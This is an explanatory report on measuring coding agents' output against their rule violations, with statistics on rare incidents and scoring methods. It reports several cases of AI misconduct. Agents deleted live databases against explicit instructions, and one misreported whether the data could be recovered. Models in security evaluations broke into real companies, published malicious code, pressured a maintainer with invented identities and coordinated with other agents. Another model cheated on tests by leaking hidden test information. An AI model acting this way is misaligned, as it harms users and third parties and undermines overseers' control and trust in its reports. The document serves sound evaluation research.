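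Even if the revert rate stays flat, a company that merges twice as many changes has twice as many reverts to deal with.

### Shares of AI-written code

Companies often announce how much of their code AI writes. According to Infobae, Spotify said in February 2026 that its developers had not written a line of code since December. AI laboratories publish similar figures for their own code. These figures are self-reported and measure activity, and companies usually do not publish a definition of what counts as AI-written. The laboratories also sell AI coding tools.

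The share of work done by AI is a poor measure of productivity, even when it is accurate. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%, while total output roughly doubled. Output would have grown tenfold if people had still written as many pull requests themselves as before. Instead, developers had AI write most of the code and spent their own time on instructions, checking and review.

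Shares also depend heavily on who measures them and where. METR mentions that Claude Code wrote roughly 4% of all commits on GitHub in early 2026. The share at a single company could still be 90%, because GitHub includes millions of projects whose owners use a different tool or none.

### Why team records rarely show rule violations

None of these studies reports a violation rate, and most of the records they use lack the information needed to calculate one. Pull request counts, for example, don't show which rules or permissions applied to the agent. To identify violations, researchers would need to know which instruction file was in force, what the developer had asked for, and what the agent did along the way. Voria and colleagues linked instruction files to commits, but they could evaluate only about one in seven of the instructions they extracted.

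He and colleagues collected usage logs from the company's AI tools, covering the number of lines suggested and written, developers' acceptance rate, and token spending. These figures measure how heavily someone used an agent, but not whether the agent reproduced a bug before fixing it, read a file of passwords or ran a forbidden command.

Some violations leave no trace in the repository. Teams normally keep credentials out of version control, so if an agent deleted the only copy of a credentials file like the `.env.old` in OverEager-Bench, the pull request would not show the deletion. The team would find out only when somebody needed the file.

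Reviewers catch some broken rules, and these may account for part of the rise in change requests at the Harvard companies. But GitHub's statistics count change requests without distinguishing a broken project rule from a bug or a disagreement about naming, because the reason is in the reviewer's comments. A team could learn more by storing each run's trajectory and the version of the instruction file that applied with the pull request, and having someone check a random sample of runs against the rules.

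## Incident reports and the arithmetic of rare violations

Some violations leave no trace in a repository but become public because they do enough damage to be noticed. Reports of these incidents describe what the agent was doing, which protections failed and what harm resulted, details that a violation rate doesn't include.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a platform on which an agent builds software from a conversation. He had declared a freeze, which meant the agent was supposed to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction it broke as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Lemkin discovered the loss on the ninth day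 of his trial, apparently within about a day of the deletion.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back. He recovered it himself, and The Stack (2025) points out that Replit's own documentation described a rollback feature that covers database changes. If Lemkin had relied on the agent's report, he might have given up on data he could still recover. The agent also apologized and claimed to have "panicked". This claim is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain itself will generate a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and announced that the platform would separate development databases from live ones.

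The second case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. An agent in the Cursor editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. The volume held the live database and its backups. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

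Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that nobody had asked the agent to delete the database. The agent had also used an access token it found on the user's machine, which allowed far more than the job required. The founder published his account the next day. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April.

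Railway's dashboard already delayed every deletion by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but the route the agent took had no such delay. Railway has since added one, so the same command would now do a customer much less harm. The severity of a violation therefore depends on the surrounding infrastructure as well as on the agent.

### Anthropic's search of its own evaluations

The next incidents happened during security tests, not ordinary programming. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems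 of three real organisations.

In all six, the agent had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left the connection open.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its reasoning in all four eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop.
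- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
- In one run, an internal research model compromised a company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompt was wrong and set no limits on where the models could look. This fairly describes much of what happened, but it also serves Anthropic's interests, and it fits the four Opus 4.7 runs least well. No one had authorised the models to access these companies, so all six runs count as violations under this report's definition, though by the model and harness together.

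The earliest of the six dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone knew. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR.

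### What an incident count leaves out

The database deletions became known within about a day, whereas the intrusions took months and a deliberate search to uncover. A company can't operate without its database, but it can easily fail to notice that somebody has copied a few hundred rows. Public incidents therefore over-represent violations that destroy something. They also over-represent victims with an audience, since both Lemkin and the founder of PocketOS told their stories on X and the press then covered them.

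Collections of incidents inherit these biases. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) in its entry on PocketOS. That article dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25, 2026", but the Friday was 24 April, the date given in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The error is harmless, but it shows how closely such a catalogue depends on press coverage.

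The more serious gap is the denominator. Two famous deletions in ten months could come from agents that delete a live database once in 100,000 runs or once in a billion. Even a published denominator needs care:

- Six runs out of 141,006 is one in about 23,500.
- Three incidents in the same runs is one in 47,000.
- Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and, as Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports, found nothing beyond the four known incidents. That is one in 120 million.

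The last figure is more than 2,500 times lower than the second, although no agent's behaviour had changed. Anthropic deliberately included a wide range of runs, so the larger total presumably contains many in which the agent had no opportunity to break into anything. A useful denominator counts only the runs in which the violation was possible. Even 141,006 is probably too large, because it includes runs in which Claude *could* have obtained internet access as well as those with an open connection.

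### What a clean record can rule out

A team that tests an agent before using it will often find no serious violations at all. That does not mean the rate is zero. If each run has probability p of a violation and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

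If an agent commits no violations in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero violations in 300 runs are therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a company that makes 30,000 runs a day would have about 300 violations daily.

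| Test runs, all clean | Upper limit on the rate | Violations a day at 30,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 2,850 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But an agent that does have a problem is also quite likely to pass the test. If its true violation rate is 0.1%, it has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without a violation (0.999^300) and will then commit about 30 violations a day. Lowering the upper limit to one a day would take 90,000 clean runs.

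A low nonzero rate is about as uncertain as a rate of zero. In OverEager-Bench, MiniMax-M2.7 in the OpenHands harness committed a violation in only one run, a rate of 0.2%. With one violation in n runs, the upper limit is about 4.7/n, so the true rate on those scenarios could be around 1%.

The formula also holds only if the detector catches every violation. If it catches only a share s of them, the limit becomes 3/(s·n), so 300 clean runs with a detector that catches half of violations give a limit of 2%. Detectors do miss violations in practice, as Anthropic's first search missed an incident. The limit also can't be calculated without n. METR (2026) wrote in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is reassuring, but a reader would need the number of runs scanned to calculate a limit on the rate.

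### AISI's 122 runs

*Incident Report* (2026), published in August by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), does give a well-defined number of runs. It covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them against real people. The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic and stopped the runs within an hour.

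Ten of 122 is 8.2%. A common way to put a range around such a figure is the Wilson interval,

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it gives 4.5% to 14.4%. The table applies the same formula to each group of models. AISI traced both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions to one run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5.

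| Model | Runs | Runs with a violation | Rate (95% interval) | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% (11.4% to 35.2%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% (0.5% to 14.5%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (0% to 8.0%) | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% (4.5% to 14.4%) | 19 |

The 8.2% figure depends on the mix of models, and would have been higher if AISI had given Mythos 5 a larger share of the runs. The other five models had clean records, but they averaged only about nine runs each. Nine clean runs rule out only violation rates above 28%, which is higher than the rate observed for Mythos 5.

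None of these rates applies to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt suggested that the task had no permitted solution.

#### Actions, runs and severity

AISI explains that the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours, mainly a single sustained effort to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent invented several identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. The effort lasted about 34.5 hours, according to a timeline from AISI's technical report reproduced by Willison (2026). A count of actions depends on how finely an analyst divides up such an effort. Counting runs avoids this problem but gives the effort the same weight as a run with one minor overstep.

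Neither count measures harm. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions had caused real-world harm, whereas one action in one run took PocketOS offline for 30 hours. Actual harm is also an incomplete measure of severity, because it depends partly on luck and other people's vigilance. AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. An evaluator could record the number of runs affected, the worst outcome that occurred and the worst that was realistically possible.

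### When runs are not independent

The Wilson interval and the rule of three both assume that runs are independent. Runs that share a cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. All four Opus 4.7 runs that Anthropic found used the same scenario, in which the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, so they are closer to one observation than to four. The faulty prompt in AISI's evaluation is another shared cause.

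Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If runs come in groups of m, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are (0 if no more alike than any other runs, 1 if always identical), then

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Suppose, for illustration, that AISI's 122 runs fell into groups of ten with ρ = 0.3. They would be equivalent to about 33 independent runs, and the interval around 8.2% would widen from 4.5%–14.4% to roughly 3%–22%. The correction matters just as much for records with no violations. A team that runs 30 tasks ten times each without a violation has 300 runs, but if repetitions of a task always turn out the same way, it has only 30 independent results. The upper limit on its violation rate is then 9.5% rather than 1%.

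Some of AISI's runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and included instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. When runs can influence one another this way, a violation in one can make violations in others more likely, so the violation rate may rise with the number of agents. Testing each agent in isolation would not detect this.

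Dependence between violations also changes what an average means. An average of 300 violations a day could mean about 300 every day, or it could mean none on most days and 3,000 on one day in ten, after a faulty change to a shared prompt. A team that could handle the first pattern might be overwhelmed by the second.

### Replaying an incident

An incident can also be the starting point for an experiment. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes how Anthropic replayed AISI's most serious case from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

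The 83% is a conditional rate, and the rate per run is

P(violation) = P(reaching that situation) × P(violation, given that situation)

If one run in 1,000 reached such a situation, this route would produce violations in 0.083% of runs. An evaluator would need about 3,600 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing one, but could use 100 replays to measure how often runs that reach the situation end in a violation, to within about 7 points. How often runs reach the situation has to be estimated from records of real use. The comparison between models is also somewhat unfair to Mythos 5, because the replays start from a run in which that model went on to attack.

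In AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulated versions of the evaluation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other providers gave similar results, so the fact that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions is not a reason to consider the other models safe.

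## Reporting the two measures separately or as one score

A team choosing between two agents may find that one finishes more work and the other breaks fewer rules. In this invented example, each agent makes 1,000 runs on the same tasks.

| Agent | Completed runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 800 (80%) | 120 (12%) |
| B | 700 (70%) | 30 (3%) |

The team can compare the two rates side by side or combine them into a single score. There are several ways to combine them, and not all of them rank the same agent first.

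### Two separate rates

Researchers separated the two measures before coding agents existed. Safety Gym, which OpenAI published in November 2019, is a set of simulated environments in which robots learn by trial and error to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding fragile objects and dangerous areas. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, measures task success with a "reward" and unsafe contact with a separate "cost".

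Their reason was that merging the two means choosing the size of the penalty for unsafe behaviour, without being able to work out beforehand which penalty will produce the required level of safety. The robot learns to behave unsafely if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large.

Newer benchmarks for AI agents also report safety separately. In *LiveClawBench* (2026), which covers assistant tasks, the most capable model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, scored 51.3 out of 100 on safety, while GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 scored 59.5 and 58.6. The safety score comes from only 12 cases, so the gap may be due to chance. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which covers agents in businesses, shows why safety should be reported alongside task completion. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.991 for safety but left 15.8% of the legitimate comparison tasks incomplete.

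Separate rates let readers apply their own priorities. A hobbyist might accept A's violations in exchange for 100 more finished jobs, while a bank might not. But the rates alone determine which agent is better only when one is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Ray and colleagues call this dominance, and neither A nor B dominates the other.

### What two rates say about clean completions

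The team might want to know how many runs were both completed and free of violations. It can't calculate this number from the two rates alone, because they don't show how many completed runs had violations.

Agent A has 200 unfinished runs, which is enough room for all 120 of its violating runs. In that case, all 800 completed runs are clean. At the other extreme, all 120 violating runs were completed, which leaves 800 − 120 = 680 clean completions. The same reasoning gives B between 670 and 700. In general, if c is the completion rate and v is the violation rate, the joint rate lies between

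max(0, c − v) and min(c, 1 − v).

The two ranges overlap, so either agent may lead. A could be ahead by up to 130 runs (800 against 670), and B by up to 20 (700 against 680). B can lead only if A completed at least 101 of its 120 violating runs. If violations were equally common in completed and unfinished runs, A would lead 704 to 679. But an agent sometimes finishes a job because it broke a rule, for instance by switching off a check that was blocking it. If most of A's violations are like that, B may well be ahead.

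Zhu and colleagues' published results for ANCHOR also omit the joint rate. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 43.6% of the 358 tasks and fully complied on 19.0%, so it completed at least 24.6% (88 tasks) without full compliance. Its joint rate could be anywhere from 0% to 19.0%.

GPT-5.4 in the same harness completed 36.9% of tasks and complied fully in 12.0%, so it did both in between 0% and 12.0% of tasks. Opus 4.8 scored higher on both published measures, but this does not prove that it completed more tasks with full compliance.

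An evaluator who has scored both measures on the same runs can close this gap without more runs or scoring by publishing four counts instead of two. Suppose the counts for A and B are as follows.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, no violation | 690 | 690 |
| Completed, with a violation | 110 | 10 |
| Not completed, no violation | 190 | 280 |
| Not completed, with a violation | 10 | 20 |

These counts match the original rates, and readers can calculate the completion rate, the violation rate and the joint rate from them.

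### The joint rate as the main score

Some benchmarks use the share of tasks completed without breaking any rule as their headline figure. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) calls this "completion under policy" and scores each such task 1 and every other task 0. Its 375 tasks take place in web applications, including the code-hosting platform GitLab, and come with rules such as asking the user before deleting a record.

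On average, the three agents Levy and colleagues tested completed 24.3% of the tasks, but completed 15.0% without breaking a rule. About 38% of the completions therefore broke at least one rule. All three agents used GPT-4o, now an old model, and the main figures count a task as a success if any of three attempts succeeded. When Levy and colleagues required a clean completion in all three attempts, the scores fell to between 2% and 5%.

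*OSGuard* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that operate a computer. In one task, the agent has to delete the user's YouTube history without changing the rest of the browsing history. When a run fails its safety checks, the evaluator records which condition the agent broke alongside the single score.

The joint rate suits a user who has no use for a result obtained by breaking the rules. Levy and colleagues point out that it penalises excessive caution as well as recklessness, since an agent that does nothing scores zero. It can also change which agent looks best. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) uses an overall score that covers both completion and safety. In the OpenClaw harness, Claude Opus 4.6 completed more tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini had the highest overall score, at only 0.32, because it was safer.

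#### Three conditions on one delivery

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Take It from Here*, use a joint rate with three conditions. They gave agents a project that was already under way, together with the earlier conversation with the client, and asked for the client's next change. A delivery counts only if it passes all three checks:

- The build check tests whether the code builds or the project files are valid.
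- The target check tests whether the agent made the requested change.
- The regression check tests whether the project still meets earlier requirements that remain in force.

Six combinations of model and harness each attempted 37 such tasks. On average, 58.56% of the results passed the build check, 6.31% the target check and 51.35% the regression check. The delivery rate, which is the share that passed all three, was 4.95%. It can't be calculated from the three separate rates, which are compatible with anything from 0% to 6.31%. If the checks were independent, it would be about 1.9%.

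The percentages correspond to only 14 of the 222 results containing the requested change, and 11 of those 14 also passed the other two checks. The main obstacle was therefore making the change at all. The delivery rate alone would not show this, so it is worth publishing the separate pass rates too, as Wang, Fu and colleagues do. The exact percentages are uncertain because the tasks come from only seven projects and each combination had one attempt at each task.

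#### What the joint rate hides

In the table of four counts, A and B both have a joint rate of 69%, although A has four times as many violating runs. The joint rate groups together all outcomes other than completing the task without a violation, so an agent that gives up and says so scores the same as one that fails and also deletes a database.

The joint rate also gives no credit for correctly stopping, so every agent would score zero on the ScopeBench tasks that cannot be finished within the authorised scope. Feng and colleagues avoid this in V³AST-Bench by recording a harmless run as "stopped" when no safe way to finish exists, and as "incomplete" when one does.

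The joint rate also depends on how many rules apply. In ST-WebAgentBench, completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while ordinary completion hardly changed. An agent that often breaks rules may therefore get the same joint rate, say 15%, on tasks with few rules as a more compliant agent gets on tasks with many.

### A penalty for each violation

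A weighted sum subtracts a penalty w for each violating run from the number of completed runs:

score = completed runs − w × violating runs

The two agents tie when 800 − 120w = 700 − 30w. This gives 90w = 100, so w is about 1.11.

| Penalty w | A's score | B's score | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 700 | A |
| 1 | 680 | 670 | A |
| 1.11 | 667 | 667 | Tie |
| 2 | 560 | 640 | B |
| 7 | −40 | 490 | B |

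The weight is the number of completed runs that one violating run cancels out. A team that considers one violation as bad as losing two finished jobs should choose B. At weights above about 6.7 (800/120), A's score is negative, so the team would be better off with no agent than with A. To calculate the score, people have to state a trade-off that they might otherwise make without noticing, and anyone who disagrees with the weight can substitute another.

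Averaging the completion rate and the share of clean runs still involves a choice of weight. The average, 84.0% for A and 83.5% for B, ranks the agents exactly as w = 1 does, so it assumes that one violation cancels one completed run. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to the indices that rank countries, notes that equal weights are still weights and that all weights are essentially value judgements. It also describes a long dispute between people who favour a single summary figure because it attracts attention and people who would stop at separate indicators because they consider the weights arbitrary.

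#### When good scores make up for bad ones

In a weighted sum, a better result on one measure can offset a worse result on another, which the OECD handbook calls compensation. A's 100 extra completions outweigh its 90 extra violating runs whenever w is below 1.11. That trade-off may be reasonable when the violations are untidy files, but it seems wrong when they are leaked passwords.

*Take It from Here* shows how badly a combined score can mislead when high results on some checks offset low results on others. In a second experiment, Wang, Fu and colleagues gave the agents a correct description of how the project should look after the change. The table adds an unweighted average of the three checks, which they do not use.

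| Agents and condition | Build | Target | Regression | Average of the three | All three passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six, conversation history | 58.56% | 6.31% | 51.35% | 38.7% | 4.95% |
| All six, correct requirements | 96.40% | 9.01% | 90.99% | 65.5% | 8.11% |
| GPT-6 Sol, correct requirements | 94.59% | 16.22% | 81.08% | 64.0% | 13.51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, correct requirements | 100% | 0% | 100% | 66.7% | 0% |

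With the correct requirements, the average rises by 27 points but complete deliveries rise by only three. Claude Sonnet 5, which delivered nothing, also has a higher average than GPT-6 Sol, which delivered five of its 37 tasks. Every project passed the build and regression checks before the agent started, so an agent that changed nothing would also average 66.7%.

The handbook describes a partial remedy, the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root. It reduces compensation because a very low score on one measure lowers it much more than it lowers an ordinary average. Sonnet 5's geometric mean would be zero. For A and B the change makes little difference. A scores √(0.80 × 0.88) = 83.9% and B scores √(0.70 × 0.97) = 82.4%. The geometric mean still allows some compensation, so if no amount of one measure should make up for a loss on the other, the handbook recommends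 a method that allows none.

#### How the weight picks the winner

The Safety Gym results show how much a combined score can depend on the weight given to each measure. Ray and colleagues trained robots with five methods in 18 environments, and scaled the results so that PPO, a standard method with no safety limit, scores 1.0 on both measures.

| Training method | Reward | Violation of the safety limit |
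|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 |
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 |

If the combined score is the reward minus w times the violation, TRPO scores highest for any w below about 0.58, CPO between 0.58 and 0.79, and TRPO-Lagrangian above that. A researcher who chose w after seeing the results could therefore have made any of the three come first. For weighted versions of their own compliance rates, Zhu and colleagues suggest fixing the weights before comparing any systems. The weights could then reflect the documented priorities of whoever will use the agent.

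### A limit that agents must meet first

A gate is the simplest way to prevent high productivity from offsetting poor compliance. If the team accepts no agent with a violation rate above 5%, it rejects A no matter how much work A finishes, and B is the only candidate left.

Ray and colleagues rank any robot that breaks the safety limit below every robot that meets it, and they compare rewards only among those that meet it. They argue that there is usually a point beyond which making a system safer makes no useful difference, and that a threshold can represent that point. Cognition's FrontierCode instead applies a gate to each run, giving a score of zero to any patch that fails one "blocker".

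Gates suit rules that nobody should be able to trade away, such as a ban on deleting live data. But the threshold is a judgement, and small differences near it can have large effects. With a 5% gate, an agent at 4.9% passes and one at 5.1% fails, although nobody could tell them apart in use. With a 15% gate, both A and B would pass, and A would win on completion.

The measured rate is also uncertain, so a cautious evaluator would require the top of the confidence interval to be below the threshold. B's interval after 1,000 runs is 2.1% to 4.2%, which meets a 5% gate. If B had made only 100 runs, with three violations, the interval would be 1.0% to 8.5% and B would fail. In one part of DeputyBench, four models each caused harm in at most one of 84 runs. The upper limit on the rate is about 3.6% for a model with no harmful runs and about 5.6% for a model with one, so one harmful run would be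 enough for a model to fail a 5% gate.

A gate on the overall violation rate counts a missing changelog entry the same as a leaked password. The team could set a separate gate for each level of severity, but checking a very low limit on the most serious violations would take far more runs.

### Putting a price on each outcome

Expected cost takes severity into account directly. The team estimates what a completed run is worth and what each kind of violation costs, then multiplies each amount by how often the outcome occurs:

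net value per run = c × (value of a completed run) − Σ (rate of each kind of violation × its cost)

Suppose a completed run is worth $100, a minor violation costs $20 of someone's time to fix, and destroying live data costs $20,000. All of A's 120 violations are minor. B has 28 minor violations and destroyed live data in two runs.

| Per 1,000 runs | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of completed runs | $80,000 | $70,000 |
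| Cost of minor violations | $2,400 | $560 |
| Cost of destroyed data | $0 | $40,000 |
| Net value | $77,600 | $29,440 |

A is now far ahead, even though it failed the 5% gate and B passed it. Counting violating runs would not reveal this, because B has only a quarter as many as A. Of the methods described here, expected cost comes closest to what a business wants to know.

It also depends heavily on the numbers that are hardest to measure. Two serious violations in 1,000 runs are consistent with a true rate of about 0.5 to 7.3 per 1,000, so the expected cost of destroyed data could be from $11,000 to $145,000. A had no serious violations in 1,000 runs, but its true rate could still be three per 1,000, which would cost $60,000. If A's rate were that high and B's were at the low end of its range, B would score higher, with $58,000 against A's $18,000. The prices are also guesses, since few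 teams know what a leaked customer list would cost them.

An average can also be the wrong thing to minimise. A small company might survive 1,000 losses of $100 but not one loss of $100,000. Ray and colleagues mention earlier research that instead limits the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes.

Safety Gym uses a simple form of expected cost, the average total cost of an episode. By default, any unsafe interaction has a cost of 1 per time step, so hitting a vase and entering a dangerous area count the same. This avoids having to estimate a separate cost for each kind of interaction, but it gives up most of the advantage of using costs.

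### Safety on tasks the agent can do

An agent may break few rules because it gets little done, and none of the violation rates so far accounts for this. A third agent, C, completes only 100 of its 1,000 runs and has violations in 20. Its violation rate is 2%, lower than B's, and it passes the 5% gate.

Suppose the team also gives each agent a harmless version of every task, as Feng and colleagues do in V³AST-Bench, to find out which tasks the agent can do. For simplicity, assume that every violation happened on a task the agent can do.

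| Agent | Violations in all runs | Runs on tasks it can do | Violations in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0% | 900 | 13.3% |
| B | 3.0% | 800 | 3.8% |
| C | 2.0% | 125 | 16.0% |

C looks safest by the first measure and least safe by the second. If a developer improved C's skills without otherwise changing its behaviour, its violation rate across all runs would probably rise towards 16%.

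WebVoyager seems to be a real example of a weak agent that looks compliant. In ST-WebAgentBench, it completed 12.8% of the tasks and 10.3% under policy, so about 80% of its completions were clean. Another agent, WorkArena Legacy, completed 26% of the tasks and 15% under policy, so 58% of its completions were clean. Levy and colleagues explain that WebVoyager seldom got far enough for the rules to apply, and they do not conclude that it is safer. Dividing clean completions by all completions therefore does not adequately correct for weak ability, and an evaluator needs separate evidence that the agent could have reached the risky step.

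DeputyBench gets such evidence by varying whether an action is allowed. In 27 of its tasks, agents completed the work 89.1% of the time when they had authorisation and carried out the restricted action 10.3% of the time when they did not. Because the agents could usually do the work, inability cannot explain most of their restraint when they lacked authorisation.

Conditioning on competence also has drawbacks. V³AST-Bench runs every risky task and its twin repeatedly, which takes 1,696 runs for each combination of model and harness. Each agent also has a different set of eligible tasks. A's rate covers some harder tasks that B could not do, and if those offer more opportunities for mistakes, the comparison is unfair to A. The evaluator could compare agents only on tasks that all of them can do, but including C would leave at most 125 tasks.

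The ordinary rate is more useful for planning cleanup, because a team that gives C the same mix of tasks will have violations in about 2% of runs, not the 16% given by the conditional rate. The conditional rate is more useful for judging an agent's behaviour.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

The choice between these methods can change a published result by more than a factor of 20. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

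METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Such runs pass the test but break the rules, so METR had to decide how to score them.

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
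|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first row uses a joint rate, which counts a run as a success only if it completes the task without cheating. The last row uses completion alone. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at some long tasks, with six honest successes, six honest failures and eight cheating runs. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure (6 of 20), 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating runs (6 of 12), and 70% if cheating counts as success (14 of 20).

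Time horizons magnify such differences because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. A horizon of 11.3 hours means a 50% chance of success on an 11.3-hour task. With the average slope METR has reported for other models, a horizon of 71 hours implies about an 83% chance on the same task, and a horizon of 270 hours implies about 94%.

Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the middle interval is nearly 900 times the lower end. METR's suite had few long tasks to begin with. Only five of its 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

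The most useful row depends on the question. Counting cheating as failure seems right for somebody who wants finished work within the rules. But it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if there had been no shortcut. Counting every cheating run as a success assumes the model would always have done so, which is surely too generous. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

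The first two figures also depend on how much cheating METR detected, since undetected cheating counts as honest success in both. METR adds that the prompt and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It was somewhat reassured that this model's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see. If future models show much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

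## How aggregate dashboards conceal failures

METR published all three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can see how much the result depends on how cheating is treated. Managers of coding agents more often look at a dashboard, a page of summary figures that updates as new runs come in. Each figure summarizes many runs and can stay level or improve while violations become more common or more harmful.

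### Averaging over checks

*GAMEASG-BENCH* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine combinations of model and harness on writing 47 browser games from detailed specifications. Source-level checks inspect the code without running it, mostly by searching for required text patterns, so a match inside a comment can count as a pass. Behavioural checks play the game in a browser and compare the result with the specification. A game is a strict success only if it passes every source-level check and every behavioural check of a basic or core requirement, about 21 checks per game.

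| Model | Source-level checks passed | Behavioural checks passed | Strict successes (of 47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.0% | 93.2% | 26 (55.3%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.6% | 90.4% | 24 (51.1%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.9% | 91.3% | 21 (44.7%) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.7% | 88.5% | 15 (31.9%) |
| MiniMax-M3 | 98.3% | 70.6% | 7 (14.9%) |

Across the nine combinations, the source-level rate ranges from 97.7% to 99.6%, while strict success ranges from 14.9% to 55.3%. A dashboard that showed only the source-level rate would make all nine agents look nearly perfect. It would also rank MiniMax-M3 slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra, even though GPT-6 Astra produced almost four times as many sound games.

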